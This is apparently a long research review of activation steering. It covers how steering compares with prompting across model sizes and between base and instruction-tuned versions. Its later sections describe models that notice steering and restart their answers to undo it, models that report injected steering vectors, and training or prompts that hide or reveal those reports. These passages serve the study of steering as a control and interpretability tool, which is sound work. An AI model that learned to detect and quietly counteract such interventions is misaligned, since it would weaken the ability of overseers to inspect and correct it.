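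A longer stream doesn't always mean a weaker push, because researchers compute difference-in-means vectors from each model's own activations. If those activations are twice as long, the differences between them may be too, and the push would be just as strong relative to the stream. The push can even be stronger in larger models, as it was when Wu, Zhao and Chen used one raw multiplier for every size of Qwen3. Ali and colleagues don't report the length of the stream in Llama 2, so a weak push is only a possible explanation for the decline there.

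### A wider window or a smaller effect?

Hao and colleagues did vary the strength. The larger Llama 3 lost coherence more slowly as the strength increased, and they conclude that larger models are more resistant to damage from steering. They think this is because larger models learn more robust representations, which tolerate unfamiliar activations better.

On this reading, the larger model has a wider usable window. But if each unit of strength is simply a weaker push in the larger model, the damage and the intended effect will both be smaller, and steering will be no more usable than before. It is also possible that the larger model responds less even when the push is equally strong. Some invented figures, in percentage points, show how these possibilities differ:

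| | Strength | Change in behaviour | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Larger model, same strength | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Larger model, if only the scale differs | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| Larger model, if the window is wider | 5 | 20 | 2 |
| Larger model, if steering works less well | 5 | 10 | 4 |

Someone who tested both models only at a strength of 2 could accurately report that the larger one is harder to steer or that it is more resistant to damage, but neither finding would show which of the last three rows is true. To find out, researchers need to measure the largest change in behaviour they can get in each model for a given loss of capability, at whatever strength that model requires.

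The results from Hao and colleagues only partly answer this question. Both models reached the same peak effect on multiple-choice questions, though the larger one needed about three times the steering strength. That is evidence against the last row, at least for multiple-choice questions. A difference in scale could explain both the later peak and the slower loss of coherence.

Weak steering can't explain the MMLU results. A strength of 2 should be a relatively gentle push for the larger model, yet at that strength the larger model lost more accuracy than the smaller one, however many examples went into the vector. With a vector from one example, its score fell by 60.0%, compared with 30.7% for the smaller model. With five or more examples, the smaller model improved slightly, while the larger one still lost between 7% and 14%.

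The Auto Steer comparison by Sprejer and colleagues supports a wider window in the larger model, because the tool changed behaviour by similar amounts in both of their Llama models but did less damage to the larger one. However, the comparison used only one setting per model, so it gives only one point on each curve.

### What a fair comparison would measure

Raj has worked out a procedure for measuring how far a model can be steered within a limit on lost capability, and calls the result a behaviour–capability frontier. The study covers four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. For each model and behaviour, Raj follows these steps:

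1. Compute a CAA vector at every layer, and scan all the layers at strengths of −1 and 1.
2. Test the nine layers around the best one at nine strengths from −2 to 2, and keep the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions.
3. At that layer, find the strength that changes the behaviour most while keeping the accuracy loss within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The budget applies separately to MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests, and Raj uses the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval. If no strength qualifies, the answer is not to steer.
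4. Fix the layer and strength, then measure behaviour and accuracy again on new questions.

The last step matters because a search over many settings will sometimes pick one that did well by luck. The behavioural changes averaged 0.125 on the questions Raj used for selection and 0.124 on the new ones. The chosen settings were less reliable at staying within the accuracy budget. With a budget of 1 point, the procedure chose not to steer in 32 of 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 settings passed both tests on new questions. With 3 points, 40 of 55 passed, and with 5 points, 43 of 56. Raj notes that results under the strictest budget are sensitive to the limited number of test questions, so some of those failures may not reflect real damage.

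All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so these results don't show how the frontier changes with size. A size comparison should stay within one model family, because the average behavioural change at the selected settings differed twofold between models of similar size, from 0.081 in Qwen2.5 to 0.168 in Llama 2.

The range of strengths would also have to change, because a search that stops at a strength of 2 would miss the peak in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and make that model look harder to steer than it is. Searching the same range of relative perturbation sizes in every model would be fairer. Prompting should have to meet the same accuracy budget, or the comparison will show only how steering changes with size, not how it changes relative to prompting.

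The choice of tests could also bias the result. With the 3-point budget, accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems which the budget didn't cover. A larger model usually has more abilities that a short list of tests would miss, so its frontier could look better than it should. When Raj had the steered models write free-form answers, steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended, but hallucination rose slightly whether Raj added or subtracted the vector. Two model sizes could therefore rank differently on multiple-choice questions than in conversation.

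## What instruction tuning changes

Most comparisons so far change model size and instruction tuning together. Researchers can separate the two by comparing the base and tuned versions of one model, which have the same size and structure. The few who have tried this with steering mostly find that tuning makes steering work better, so tuning doesn't only help prompting.

Tuning could affect the two methods in several ways, with different predictions:

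- Tuning may mainly make prompts work. A written instruction should then have a much larger effect in the tuned model than in the base model, while a steering vector should have about the same effect in both.
- Tuning may also make the model easier to steer. The vector for a behaviour may come out cleaner, with less unrelated material mixed in, or the later layers may turn the same vector into a larger change in the output. Either way, steering should work better in the tuned model.
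- Tuning may push some behaviours, such as refusal, to their limit. Adding the vector should then do little and subtracting it should do a lot, and the base model shouldn't show this imbalance.

More than one of these could be true, since tuning may affect refusal differently from tone or format. If a tuned model is easier to steer, the reason may be its vectors or how it responds to them. A researcher can test this by adding the tuned model's vector to the base model. If that vector steers the base model better than the base model's own vector does, tuning has produced a better vector. If the base model still responds to it less than the tuned model does, tuning has also changed how the model responds to steering.

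### Vectors borrowed from a tuned model

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, were the first to report that a borrowed vector can beat a base model's own. They used format instructions from IFEval, such as answering in lowercase, in German or as JSON (a format for structured data). For each instruction, they ran requests with and without it through the model and averaged the difference in activations at the last token of the input. They scaled the result to a length of 1, which gives a direction u, and calculated the strength separately for each token:

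a = m − h·u

Here m is the average of h·u over requests that include the instruction. The formula moves each token's activation to the level along u that the written instruction would typically produce. Stolfo and colleagues chose the layer using separate examples, and did not steer the model for any instruction where no layer helped.

The first test covered four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Without a written instruction, about 10% of answers had the right format by accident, and steering raised this to about 30%. With a written instruction alone, 60% to 90% of answers had the right format. Adding steering to the written instruction notably improved results for two of the four models.

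Stolfo and colleagues then steered the base versions of Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters. Without a written instruction, the base models' own vectors improved results only modestly, while vectors from the tuned versions made the answers meet the format much more often. They show these results in a chart without giving the percentages. With a written instruction, the smaller base model succeeded 40.5% of the time with the tuned model's vectors and 36.2% with its own, a small difference of 66 successes against 59 on 163 requests. At 9 billion parameters, steering did not significantly improve results when the prompt already included the instruction. They suggest that the quality of the vector may not be what limits that model.

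The better vectors may result from the model responding better to prompts. A vector computed from the difference between a request with "answer in lowercase" and one without it captures the behaviour only if the model reacts to the instruction. A base model often ignores the instruction, so its vector may mostly reflect the extra words. Stolfo and colleagues note that requests the model fails to follow could weaken a vector. Vectors computed from example answers, as in AxBench, don't require the model to follow instructions, so tuning might improve them less.

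The prompt layout also differs between the base and tuned models. In the tuned models, the last input token is usually a special marker that opens the model's turn. The base models have no such marker, so Stolfo and colleagues used a plain question-and-answer layout. Some of the borrowed vector's advantage may come from reading the activations at a more informative token.

No later study seems to have repeated this experiment on other base and tuned pairs. The closest follow-up, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), took the same kind of instruction vectors from the tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and applied them to the tuned 9-billion-parameter one. Because the two models have different widths, the researchers trained a map to translate activations from one to the other. The transferred vectors generally worked poorly in the larger model and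 never outperformed its own vectors. The researchers suspect the map handled the final prompt tokens badly because they trained it on ordinary web text, which doesn't contain those tokens.

*From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) reports that Venhoff and colleagues steered base models with vectors for reasoning and recovered most of the performance of models trained to reason at length before answering. This effect would be much larger than the one on format instructions, and it would suggest that reasoning training partly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has.

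### Steering the choice of a tool

*Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of comparisons. Language models can act on the world by calling tools, which means writing the name of a program to run and the details it needs. The researchers steered which tool a model calls, so that a request about the weather might lead it to set an alarm instead.

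The experiments covered 12 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They also included steering the base versions of six of these models, the five Gemma 3 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each steering vector was the difference between the mean activations at the last prompt token for two requests for the target tool and two requests for the tool that the user's request calls for.

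The researchers added this vector once, at the last layer, with a strength of 0.7. The prompt had already opened the tool call, so the model wrote a tool's name next. The main test covered all 210 ordered pairs of 15 tools, with requests that the researchers hadn't used to compute the vectors. In the eight tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters, steering made the model name the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs, compared with at most 1% without steering.

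The test also shows how often each unsteered model names the tool that the request calls for, which is a simple measure of control through the prompt. These are the results for the pairs where Wu, Wang and colleagues scored the full tool name in both versions:

| | Follows the request: base | Follows the request: tuned | Steered to another tool: base | Steered to another tool: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
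| Gemma 3 270M | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67% | 93% | 27% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 100% | 43% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 100% | 62% | 78% |

Instruction tuning clearly made steering work better in all but the smallest model, which suggests that tuning doesn't only help prompting. The base models' failures on the task don't explain the difference. Among requests where the unsteered model chose the right tool, steering succeeded in 26% of pairs in the 4-billion-parameter base model and 58% in the tuned one.

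On this test, tuning raised the steering score by more percentage points than the prompting score, but prompting was already near its maximum. Tuning improved prompting far more on BFCL, a public benchmark of tool calls. The base versions of Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 named the right tool 3% to 10% of the time, while the tuned versions did so 90% to 95% of the time. Giving the base Gemma models the opening of the call didn't help. How much tuning improves prompting therefore depends heavily on the task, and one easy test can't show which method gains more.

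The tuned 27-billion-parameter model may also be easier to steer than its score suggests. A single change at the last layer affects only the first token the model writes, and four of the 15 tools have names that begin with "get", so steering can't switch between those four. It can therefore switch at most 165 of the 210 pairs. The tuned model switched 163 and the base model 130.

Instruction tuning can't make up for a model being too weak to do the task. At 270 million parameters, neither the base model nor the tuned model responded to steering, and both scored what a model would score by naming the same tool every time. On a test with five tools, raising the steering strength to 3 left the tuned model at 20%, which is chance, and brought the base model only to 35%. Wu, Wang and colleagues did find SAE features for particular tools in this base model, so having such features isn't enough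 to make steering work.

### Does tuning matter less in larger models?

Wu, Wang and colleagues also scored all six pairs by the first token of the tool's name, which gives credit for any tool that starts the same way. The airline and retail lists come from a benchmark called τ-bench, and ToolBench is a separate collection of real tools. These are the percentages of successful switches:

| Test | Version | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B | Llama 8B |
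|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tools | Tuned | 27 | 54 | 83 | 100 | 100 | 81 |
| 15 tools | Base | 27 | 27 | 48 | 55 | 84 | 66 |
| Airline | Tuned | 10 | 77 | 94 | 90 | 77 | 80 |
| Airline | Base | 10 | 10 | 60 | 53 | 97 | 80 |
| Retail | Tuned | 0 | 53 | 76 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Retail | Base | 0 | 0 | 60 | 93 | 83 | 100 |
| ToolBench | Tuned | 27 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| ToolBench | Base | 30 | 27 | 30 | 33 | 90 | 50 |

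At 1 billion parameters, the tuned model responds to steering, while the base model mostly doesn't. At 27 billion, the two are much closer, and the base model does better on both τ-bench lists, as it does on the retail list at 12 billion. These wins are weak evidence that tuning makes anything worse, because most τ-bench and ToolBench scores come from only 30 pairs and the vectors there were built partly from the test requests. Still, the pattern suggests that predicting text gives a large base model much of what steering requires.

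Some of the base models' deficit comes from steering them too weakly. On the five-tool test, at a strength of 0.7, the tuned 27-billion-parameter Gemma switched in 59 of 60 trials and the base version in 48. At a strength of 1, the tuned model switched in all 60 and the base model in 58. But more strength doesn't always close the gap. In a separate test, the 4-billion-parameter base model peaked at 80% with a strength of 1 and fell to 65% at 3, while the tuned model stayed at 100%. For this task, tuning seems to have widened the range of strengths that work well.

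A vector can work at the last layer simply by raising the score of the target tool's name. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that the tuned models' vectors aligned 1.5 to 1.9 times better with the direction that raises this score than the base models' vectors did. More of their effect therefore goes into producing the right word, which probably explains much of the tuned models' lead. In three tuned models, removing the part of the vector that acts on the tools' names left at most 2 of 210 switches at the last layer. At the middle layers they examined, removing it left 92% to 100% of the switches.

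However, the comparison between base and tuned models covers only the last layer, so it can't show whether tuning also improves vectors in the middle layers, where researchers usually steer. The two versions seem to represent tools similarly in those layers. Vectors from one version kept 78% to 93% of the accuracy when used to identify the right tool from the other's activations. At the last layer, the tuned model's vectors kept only 54% when applied to the base model. This fits the idea that tuning mostly changes how the model turns an existing representation into output. But a small text encoder given only the request identified the tool about as well, so the two versions may share a representation of the request's topic rather than of the choice of tool.

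### Explaining by analogy

Xu compared seven base and tuned pairs with 2 to 32 billion parameters, using a single behaviour, explaining things by analogy. The vector is a difference in means between requests for an analogy and requests for a technical explanation. At high strengths it made models repeat the word "imagine" endlessly, so Xu removed the part that pushes directly towards that word. A judge model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for the quality of the analogy, fluency and relevance to the question, and the score is the harmonic mean. These are the best steered scores from a search over every layer:

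| | Base, steered | Tuned, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.38 | 3.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.36 | 3.90 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.88 | 3.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.35 | 3.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.57 | 3.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.05 | 3.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.67 | 3.20 |

Results differ more between model families than between sizes, which Xu attributes to the base models' training data. Alibaba included instruction data in Qwen 2.5's pretraining, while Google, according to Xu, kept it out of Gemma 2's. Xu concludes that every base model has a direction for analogies, and that steering along it works better the more instruction data the model was trained on. If so, comparing a Qwen base model with its tuned version understates the effect of instruction training, because the base model was already trained on some instruction data.

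That explanation is plausible, but these scores don't establish it. The base Gemma models scored about 1.2 out of 5 for relevance under all conditions, so even with perfect analogies and fluency, their overall score couldn't have exceeded 2.43. They may have scored low only because they don't answer questions. Xu acknowledges that the two explanations can't be fully separated in Gemma, and relies on Qwen to show that the effect is real. But there are no scores for the base Qwen models without steering. The 14-billion-parameter base model scored 3.05 with steering, and its tuned version scored 2.98 without steering on a similar set of requests, so steering may have added very little to the base model.

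The internal evidence is also hard to interpret. Xu measured how much the vector changed the models' next-word probabilities. In the base Gemma models the change was small (at most 0.018), and Xu takes this as a sign that the vector isn't connected to the output. The change was even smaller (0.004) in the tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen, but Xu takes that as a sign that the connection already exists. A simpler explanation for the second figure would be that the vector is too weak for the larger model.

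Xu also compared the directions in the base and tuned models. At the same layer in both versions, the cosine similarity was 0.17 to 0.46 for Qwen and 0.31 to 0.55 for Gemma, so tuning preserved the direction no better in Qwen than in Gemma. Tuning seems to preserve the direction in Qwen and reorganise it in Gemma only when the comparison uses the most similar pair of layers out of all possible pairs, which gives 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen and 0.37 to 0.66 for Gemma.

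The results for the tuned models alone are more useful, because they compare prompting and steering at three sizes within each of two families. On 300 new requests, the scores were:

| Tuned model | No steering | Steering | Prompting | Prompting − steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.04 | 3.58 | 4.18 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.22 | 3.94 | 4.54 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.18 | 3.98 | 4.62 | 0.64 |
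| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.02 | 3.40 | 3.82 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.98 | 3.78 | 4.37 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.98 | 3.28 | 4.44 | 1.16 |

In Gemma 2, prompting's lead hardly changes between 2 and 27 billion parameters, even with an ordinary difference-in-means vector. AxBench found a much larger increase over the first part of that range. Analogy is a broad target that requires no particular word, so the Gemma 2 result fits SteerEval's evidence that steering does relatively well on broad requests. In Qwen, the lead nearly triples. But all three Qwen models scored best at the highest strength Xu tried, and their scores were still rising, so the largest model might have caught up at a higher strength.

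The judge's scores may also understate the effect of steering. When 15 human raters scored the quality of analogies from three of the models, plain answers averaged 1.32, steered ones 3.16 and prompted ones 3.80, so steering achieved about three quarters of the improvement that prompting did. The judge gave plain answers from the same models about 2.7, which left much less room for steering to show an effect.

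### Behaviours close to their limit

Refusal is the natural candidate for a behaviour that tuning has pushed to its limit, and the results are as expected. In all three Llama 2 chat models that Ali and colleagues tested, subtracting the refusal vector worked better than adding it. Panickssery and colleagues' figures for the 13-billion-parameter model show the same imbalance.

The 100% limit on probability may not fully explain why subtracting the vector changes refusal more than adding it does. Comparing odds roughly corrects for this limit, because odds can keep rising as a probability approaches 1. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the vector multiplied the odds of refusal by about 1.7, while subtracting it divided them by about 2.8, so some imbalance remains. The correction is imperfect because the average starting probability of 0.78 can include many questions that the model was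 already certain to refuse. These results also all come from chat models, and without the same test on base Llama 2, they can't show that tuning caused the imbalance.

Compliance with format instructions can also get close to perfect. When Stolfo and colleagues prompted tuned models to add a title or choose one of three fixed answers, the models complied almost every time, so steering could add almost nothing. This result is weak evidence of how well the vectors work, because the same models had plenty of room to improve when the prompt omitted the instruction.

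Tuning might also weaken a direction's effect without any such limit. Xu describes a 2025 study by Kerl in which SAE features for refusal carried over from a base model to its tuned version but no longer influenced the output in the same way. Wu, Wang and colleagues cite similar work on toxicity by Lee and colleagues, in which preference training changed how a direction affected the text but not the direction itself. If these results are typical, a vector could remain useful for detecting a behaviour after it is no longer useful for controlling it, and safety training could make some behaviours harder to steer even while tuning makes tool choice easier to steer.

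### The missing comparison

No benchmark seems to compare prompting and steering in base and tuned versions of the same models across several sizes. Wu and colleagues steered only tuned models in AxBench, although they took the SAE features for the smaller model from its base version. The more recent *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) again uses the tuned versions of Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters. Xu used paired base and tuned models but prompted only the tuned ones. Stolfo and colleagues tested both methods on base models, but at only two sizes.

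Such a comparison would help explain why prompting's score rose between the two AxBench models. If their base versions respond about equally badly to the same prompts, most of the rise is due to tuning, or to larger models getting more out of it. If the larger base model already responds much better, more of the rise is due to size. The tool-calling results suggest that size can matter a good deal even without tuning, since the share of requests that base Gemma 3 followed rose from 67% at 4 billion parameters to 93% at 27 billion. But steering also improved over that range, from 27% to 62%, so there is no sign that only prompting gained from size in these base models.

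## Whether large models notice steering and undo it

Steering can also fail through steering resistance, in which the model returns to its original task while the steering vector is still active. The model generates text based on what it has already written, so it may detect that a steered answer has gone wrong and correct it.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while steering it with the vector of an SAE feature for body positions. The model began its answer with standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, though with a stray mention of Snell's law from optics. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

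If larger models notice and undo steering more often, steering could weaken with size even when researchers choose a good vector, layer and strength. But a model might also notice steering without being able to undo it, so researchers have to measure the two separately.

### Restarts in five models

McKenzie and colleagues gave each model 38 requests for explanations, such as how to add fractions or fold a fitted sheet. They steered every token of the answer with randomly chosen SAE features, excluding those that the request would normally activate and those with abstract labels. For each feature, they set the strength so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100, compared with about 90 without steering. Matching how badly steering disrupts each model, instead of using the same multiplier for all of them, avoids a weakness of many earlier comparisons.

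The judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, counted a new attempt only when a model explicitly started again, for example by writing "let me try again". Each model produced between 4,512 and 4,948 steered answers. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and in about half of these the last attempt was better than the first, so it corrected itself successfully in 3.8% of all answers. The other four models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and corrected themselves successfully in less than 1%. Without steering, the five models never restarted in a total of 7,892 answers.

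Further tests on the 70-billion-parameter model changed one thing at a time:

| Condition | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with SAE features | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Same, with 26 selected features switched off | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Same, with 26 random features switched off | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Same, with an instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| Steering with vectors from Wikipedia articles | 5.4% | 3.6% |

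The last row suggests that the restarts aren't peculiar to SAE features, although it covers only 278 answers.

### What makes the model start again?

The model might be detecting the vector in its activations or reading what it has written. To find out, McKenzie and colleagues gave the same model the off-topic openings of steered answers as the start of its own answer and let it continue without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening. The steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of answers to the same requests.

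That steered figure is low partly because the comparison included only answers with long off-topic openings, which excluded those the model had corrected early. But the unsteered model's rates are at least close to the 7.4% in the main test, so off-topic text is evidently enough to trigger a restart without the model detecting the vector. Larger models may restart more often just because they are better at recognising that an answer doesn't fit the question.

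Steering also makes the correction less likely to succeed. The model improved its answer in about 95% of restarts without steering, but in about 50% with it.

Once the model has returned to the question, its own relevant text could help it stay on topic. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 successful corrections and a separate relevance score. The steered model's text scored 8.7 when it had no opening text to continue from, and 30.4 when it continued from a relevant opening that was written without steering and was as long as the corrected text. The text the model had written after correcting itself scored 54.5. Relevant context therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from some internal process that counteracts the vector.

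This comparison may overstate the remainder, because it included only corrections that had succeeded, while the continuations from a clean opening were new attempts that could succeed or fail. A fairer test would also include corrections that failed.

To look for an internal process more directly, McKenzie and colleagues selected 26 features whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Switching these features off cut restarts by about a quarter, while switching off random features with similar activity didn't reduce them. This is reasonable evidence that the selected features contribute to restarts, but it doesn't show that they form a detector of off-topic text. About half were no more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones. In a smaller test on 20 new requests, switching off features of either kind reduced successful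 corrections, but only from 12 to 7 or 8 in about 240 answers.

Telling the model to stop and return to the topic whenever it noticed itself drifting raised the restart rate more than fourfold, a much larger effect than any of these features had. The effect was greater in larger models, which suggests that prompting may become better at counteracting steering as models grow. However, the instruction didn't make each restart more likely to succeed. McKenzie and colleagues also warn that larger models may simply be more likely to produce restart phrases when a prompt asks for them.

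### How much of this is due to size?

With nearly 5,000 answers per model, the difference between 3.8% and less than 1% is too large to be chance. But only one of the five models is large. It is also a later release than the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and the other three models come from a different family. McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of scale, architecture and training.

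McKenzie and colleagues also steered the models at different relative depths. They added the vector 41% of the way through the largest model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, 48% of the way through the 27-billion-parameter Gemma and about 60% of the way through the other three. That left 47 layers after the vector in the largest model and only 13 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. They chose the earlier layer for the largest model because the corrections were clearer there, possibly because more layers remained to repair the damage. Depth probably isn't the whole explanation, since they also chose the larger Gemma's layer to favour restarts and it still corrected itself in under 1% of answers. Steering the smaller Llama 41% of the way through would be a simple test of the effect of depth.

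Smaller models may also recover without saying so, which this measure would miss. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for silent recovery, but it was unreliable. A human gave an average score of 3.3 to answers that the judge had rated at least 8 out of 10 for recovery.

Even if the difference is entirely due to size, it is too small to explain much of the evidence against steering in large models. At the strength tested, the 70-billion-parameter model did not correct itself in about 96% of answers. Restarts also can't explain the decline that Ali and colleagues found in Llama 2, because their test had the model choose between two answers, without a second attempt. McKenzie and colleagues also steered only towards topics unrelated to the request. Steering towards a cheerful tone may give the model nothing to correct, since a cheerful explanation of probability still answers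 the question.

Corrections were most common at strengths slightly below the calibrated level. At higher strengths, the text became repetitive and the model recovered less often. A researcher could therefore suppress the corrections by steering harder, but the output would get worse.

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* bases part of its prediction on this behaviour in Llama 3.3, and calls for experiments on larger models. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on a larger model, or on a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Reasoning models often correct themselves even without steering, so a higher rate of self-correction in one could result from that tendency rather than its size.

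### Can a model report the vector itself?

Other research has tested whether models can detect steering before it affects their text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. The injected thoughts were steering vectors for 50 concepts, such as dust or poetry. A model succeeded only if it reported an injection before mentioning the concept and named the concept correctly. This order rules out cases where the model inferred the injection from its own output.

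Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the nine released models Lindsey tested reported a thought. Injecting the same vectors before unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain its success.

The two most capable models were best at detecting injections, but among the others, success wasn't strongly related to capability. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so it's unclear whether detection improves with scale. Base models failed because they reported injections about equally often whether or not there were any.

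Open models allow a better test of size. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested six models that accept both images and text. They showed each model a plain grey image, injected either a concept vector or a random vector of the same relative strength, and asked whether it detected a thought. As a control, they steered the model in the same way but asked only for the first word that came to mind. If a model names the concept no more often when asked about injected thoughts than in the control, steering may be making it output the word without detecting the injection.

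| Model | Reports a concept vector | Reports a random vector | Names the concept | Names it in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2.7% | 0% | 0.7% | 21.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 30.0% | 21.3% | 5.3% | No valid result |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 61.3% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 8.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 0% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 28.0% | 0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |

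No model reported a thought when shown only a grey image with no injection, but with pictures of objects, InternVL falsely reported a thought in 150 of 151 cases. Only Gemma 3 27B clearly named more concepts than ordinary steering would produce. The largest model did worse than Gemma, and one of the 8-billion-parameter models reported injections most often, so there is no clear order by size. Reports rose from 2.7% in the smaller Qwen3.5 model to 28.0% in the larger, but the two also differ in design, since the larger is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

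Other comparisons are no more consistent. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Qwen3 235B detected injections more often than Gemma 3 27B, and that neither gave false alarms under several versions of the question. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could detect injections with few false alarms, while Qwen 2.5 72B almost never reported one. The difference between the two Qwen models in that study suggests that a newer generation can matter more than a higher parameter count.

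### Training can hide what a model detects

Differences in these reports may partly reflect how readily each model reports having thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested this by removing the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B's activations. Detection of injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers suspect that tuning trains models to deny having internal states, which also suppresses reports of injections.

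But some forms of tuning seem necessary for accurate reports. The same study tested OLMo 3.1 32B after each stage of its training. The base model and the version trained on example answers both gave many false alarms and couldn't distinguish injections from controls. Accurate detection first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. So differences in tuning can distort comparisons between model sizes here too.

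A prompt can also get a model to report steering that it normally detects but doesn't report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model reported only 0.3% of them, even though its activations contained clear signs of the injection until the last few layers. After it had read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, and false alarms rose by just 0.6 percentage points.

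Even small models can do well when the task doesn't require them to talk about thoughts. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, injected a vector at one of ten marked tokens and asked the model to give the token's position or answer "none". Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Qwen3 4B was right in 54% of injected trials, Llama 3.1 8B in 44% and Gemma 3 12B in 66%. Without an injection, they correctly answered "none" in 89%, 63% and 88% of trials. Zou and colleagues used only the concepts that each model had located best in an earlier test, so these rates are higher than they would be for typical concepts.

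They also identified a small group of attention heads that affects whether the model reports any position. Resetting those heads to their normal outputs suppressed the reports, even when other heads still carried information about the position. A model that does not report steering may therefore still contain the information needed to detect it.

### Does a report show that the model recognises steering?

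Some apparent detections have simpler explanations. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that steering Llama 3.1 8B made it more inclined to answer "yes" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater. This bias fully explained the model's apparent detection of injected thoughts. The researchers note that larger models might not have this problem, and Lindsey's control suggests that Claude Opus 4.1 doesn't.

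Singh and colleagues raise the more general objection that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. In one condition, they injected nothing and instead used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it. Models that had detected real injections often called this an injection too. Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance even when it was given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt.

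This is a serious problem for claims that models can inspect their own states. It matters less for steering resistance, since a model that reacts to anything unusual could still interfere with a steering vector. For resistance, it matters more whether the model notices steering during ordinary use, when nobody has told it to look. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, and found signs of real detection in only 2 of 50 trials. A competing object can also distract the model. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced the grey image with a picture of something unrelated to the injected concept, Gemma's detection rate fell from 44.7% to 15.3%.

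### Trained detectors are easier to steer

Training models to detect steering can make detection far more reliable. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models on 500 concepts. Three quarters of the detection examples contained a concept vector, and in a third of those the prompt suggested a different concept. The remaining quarter contained a random vector or no injection. They tested the models on 121 new concepts.

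For five of the models, they also measured resistance. They chose 150 factual questions and steered each model towards a plausible wrong answer, averaging the results over six strengths. If noticing steering helped a model to resist it, the trained models should have given the wrong answer less often. They gave it more often:

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Steered to the wrong answer before | Steered to the wrong answer after |
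|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | Not tested | Not tested |

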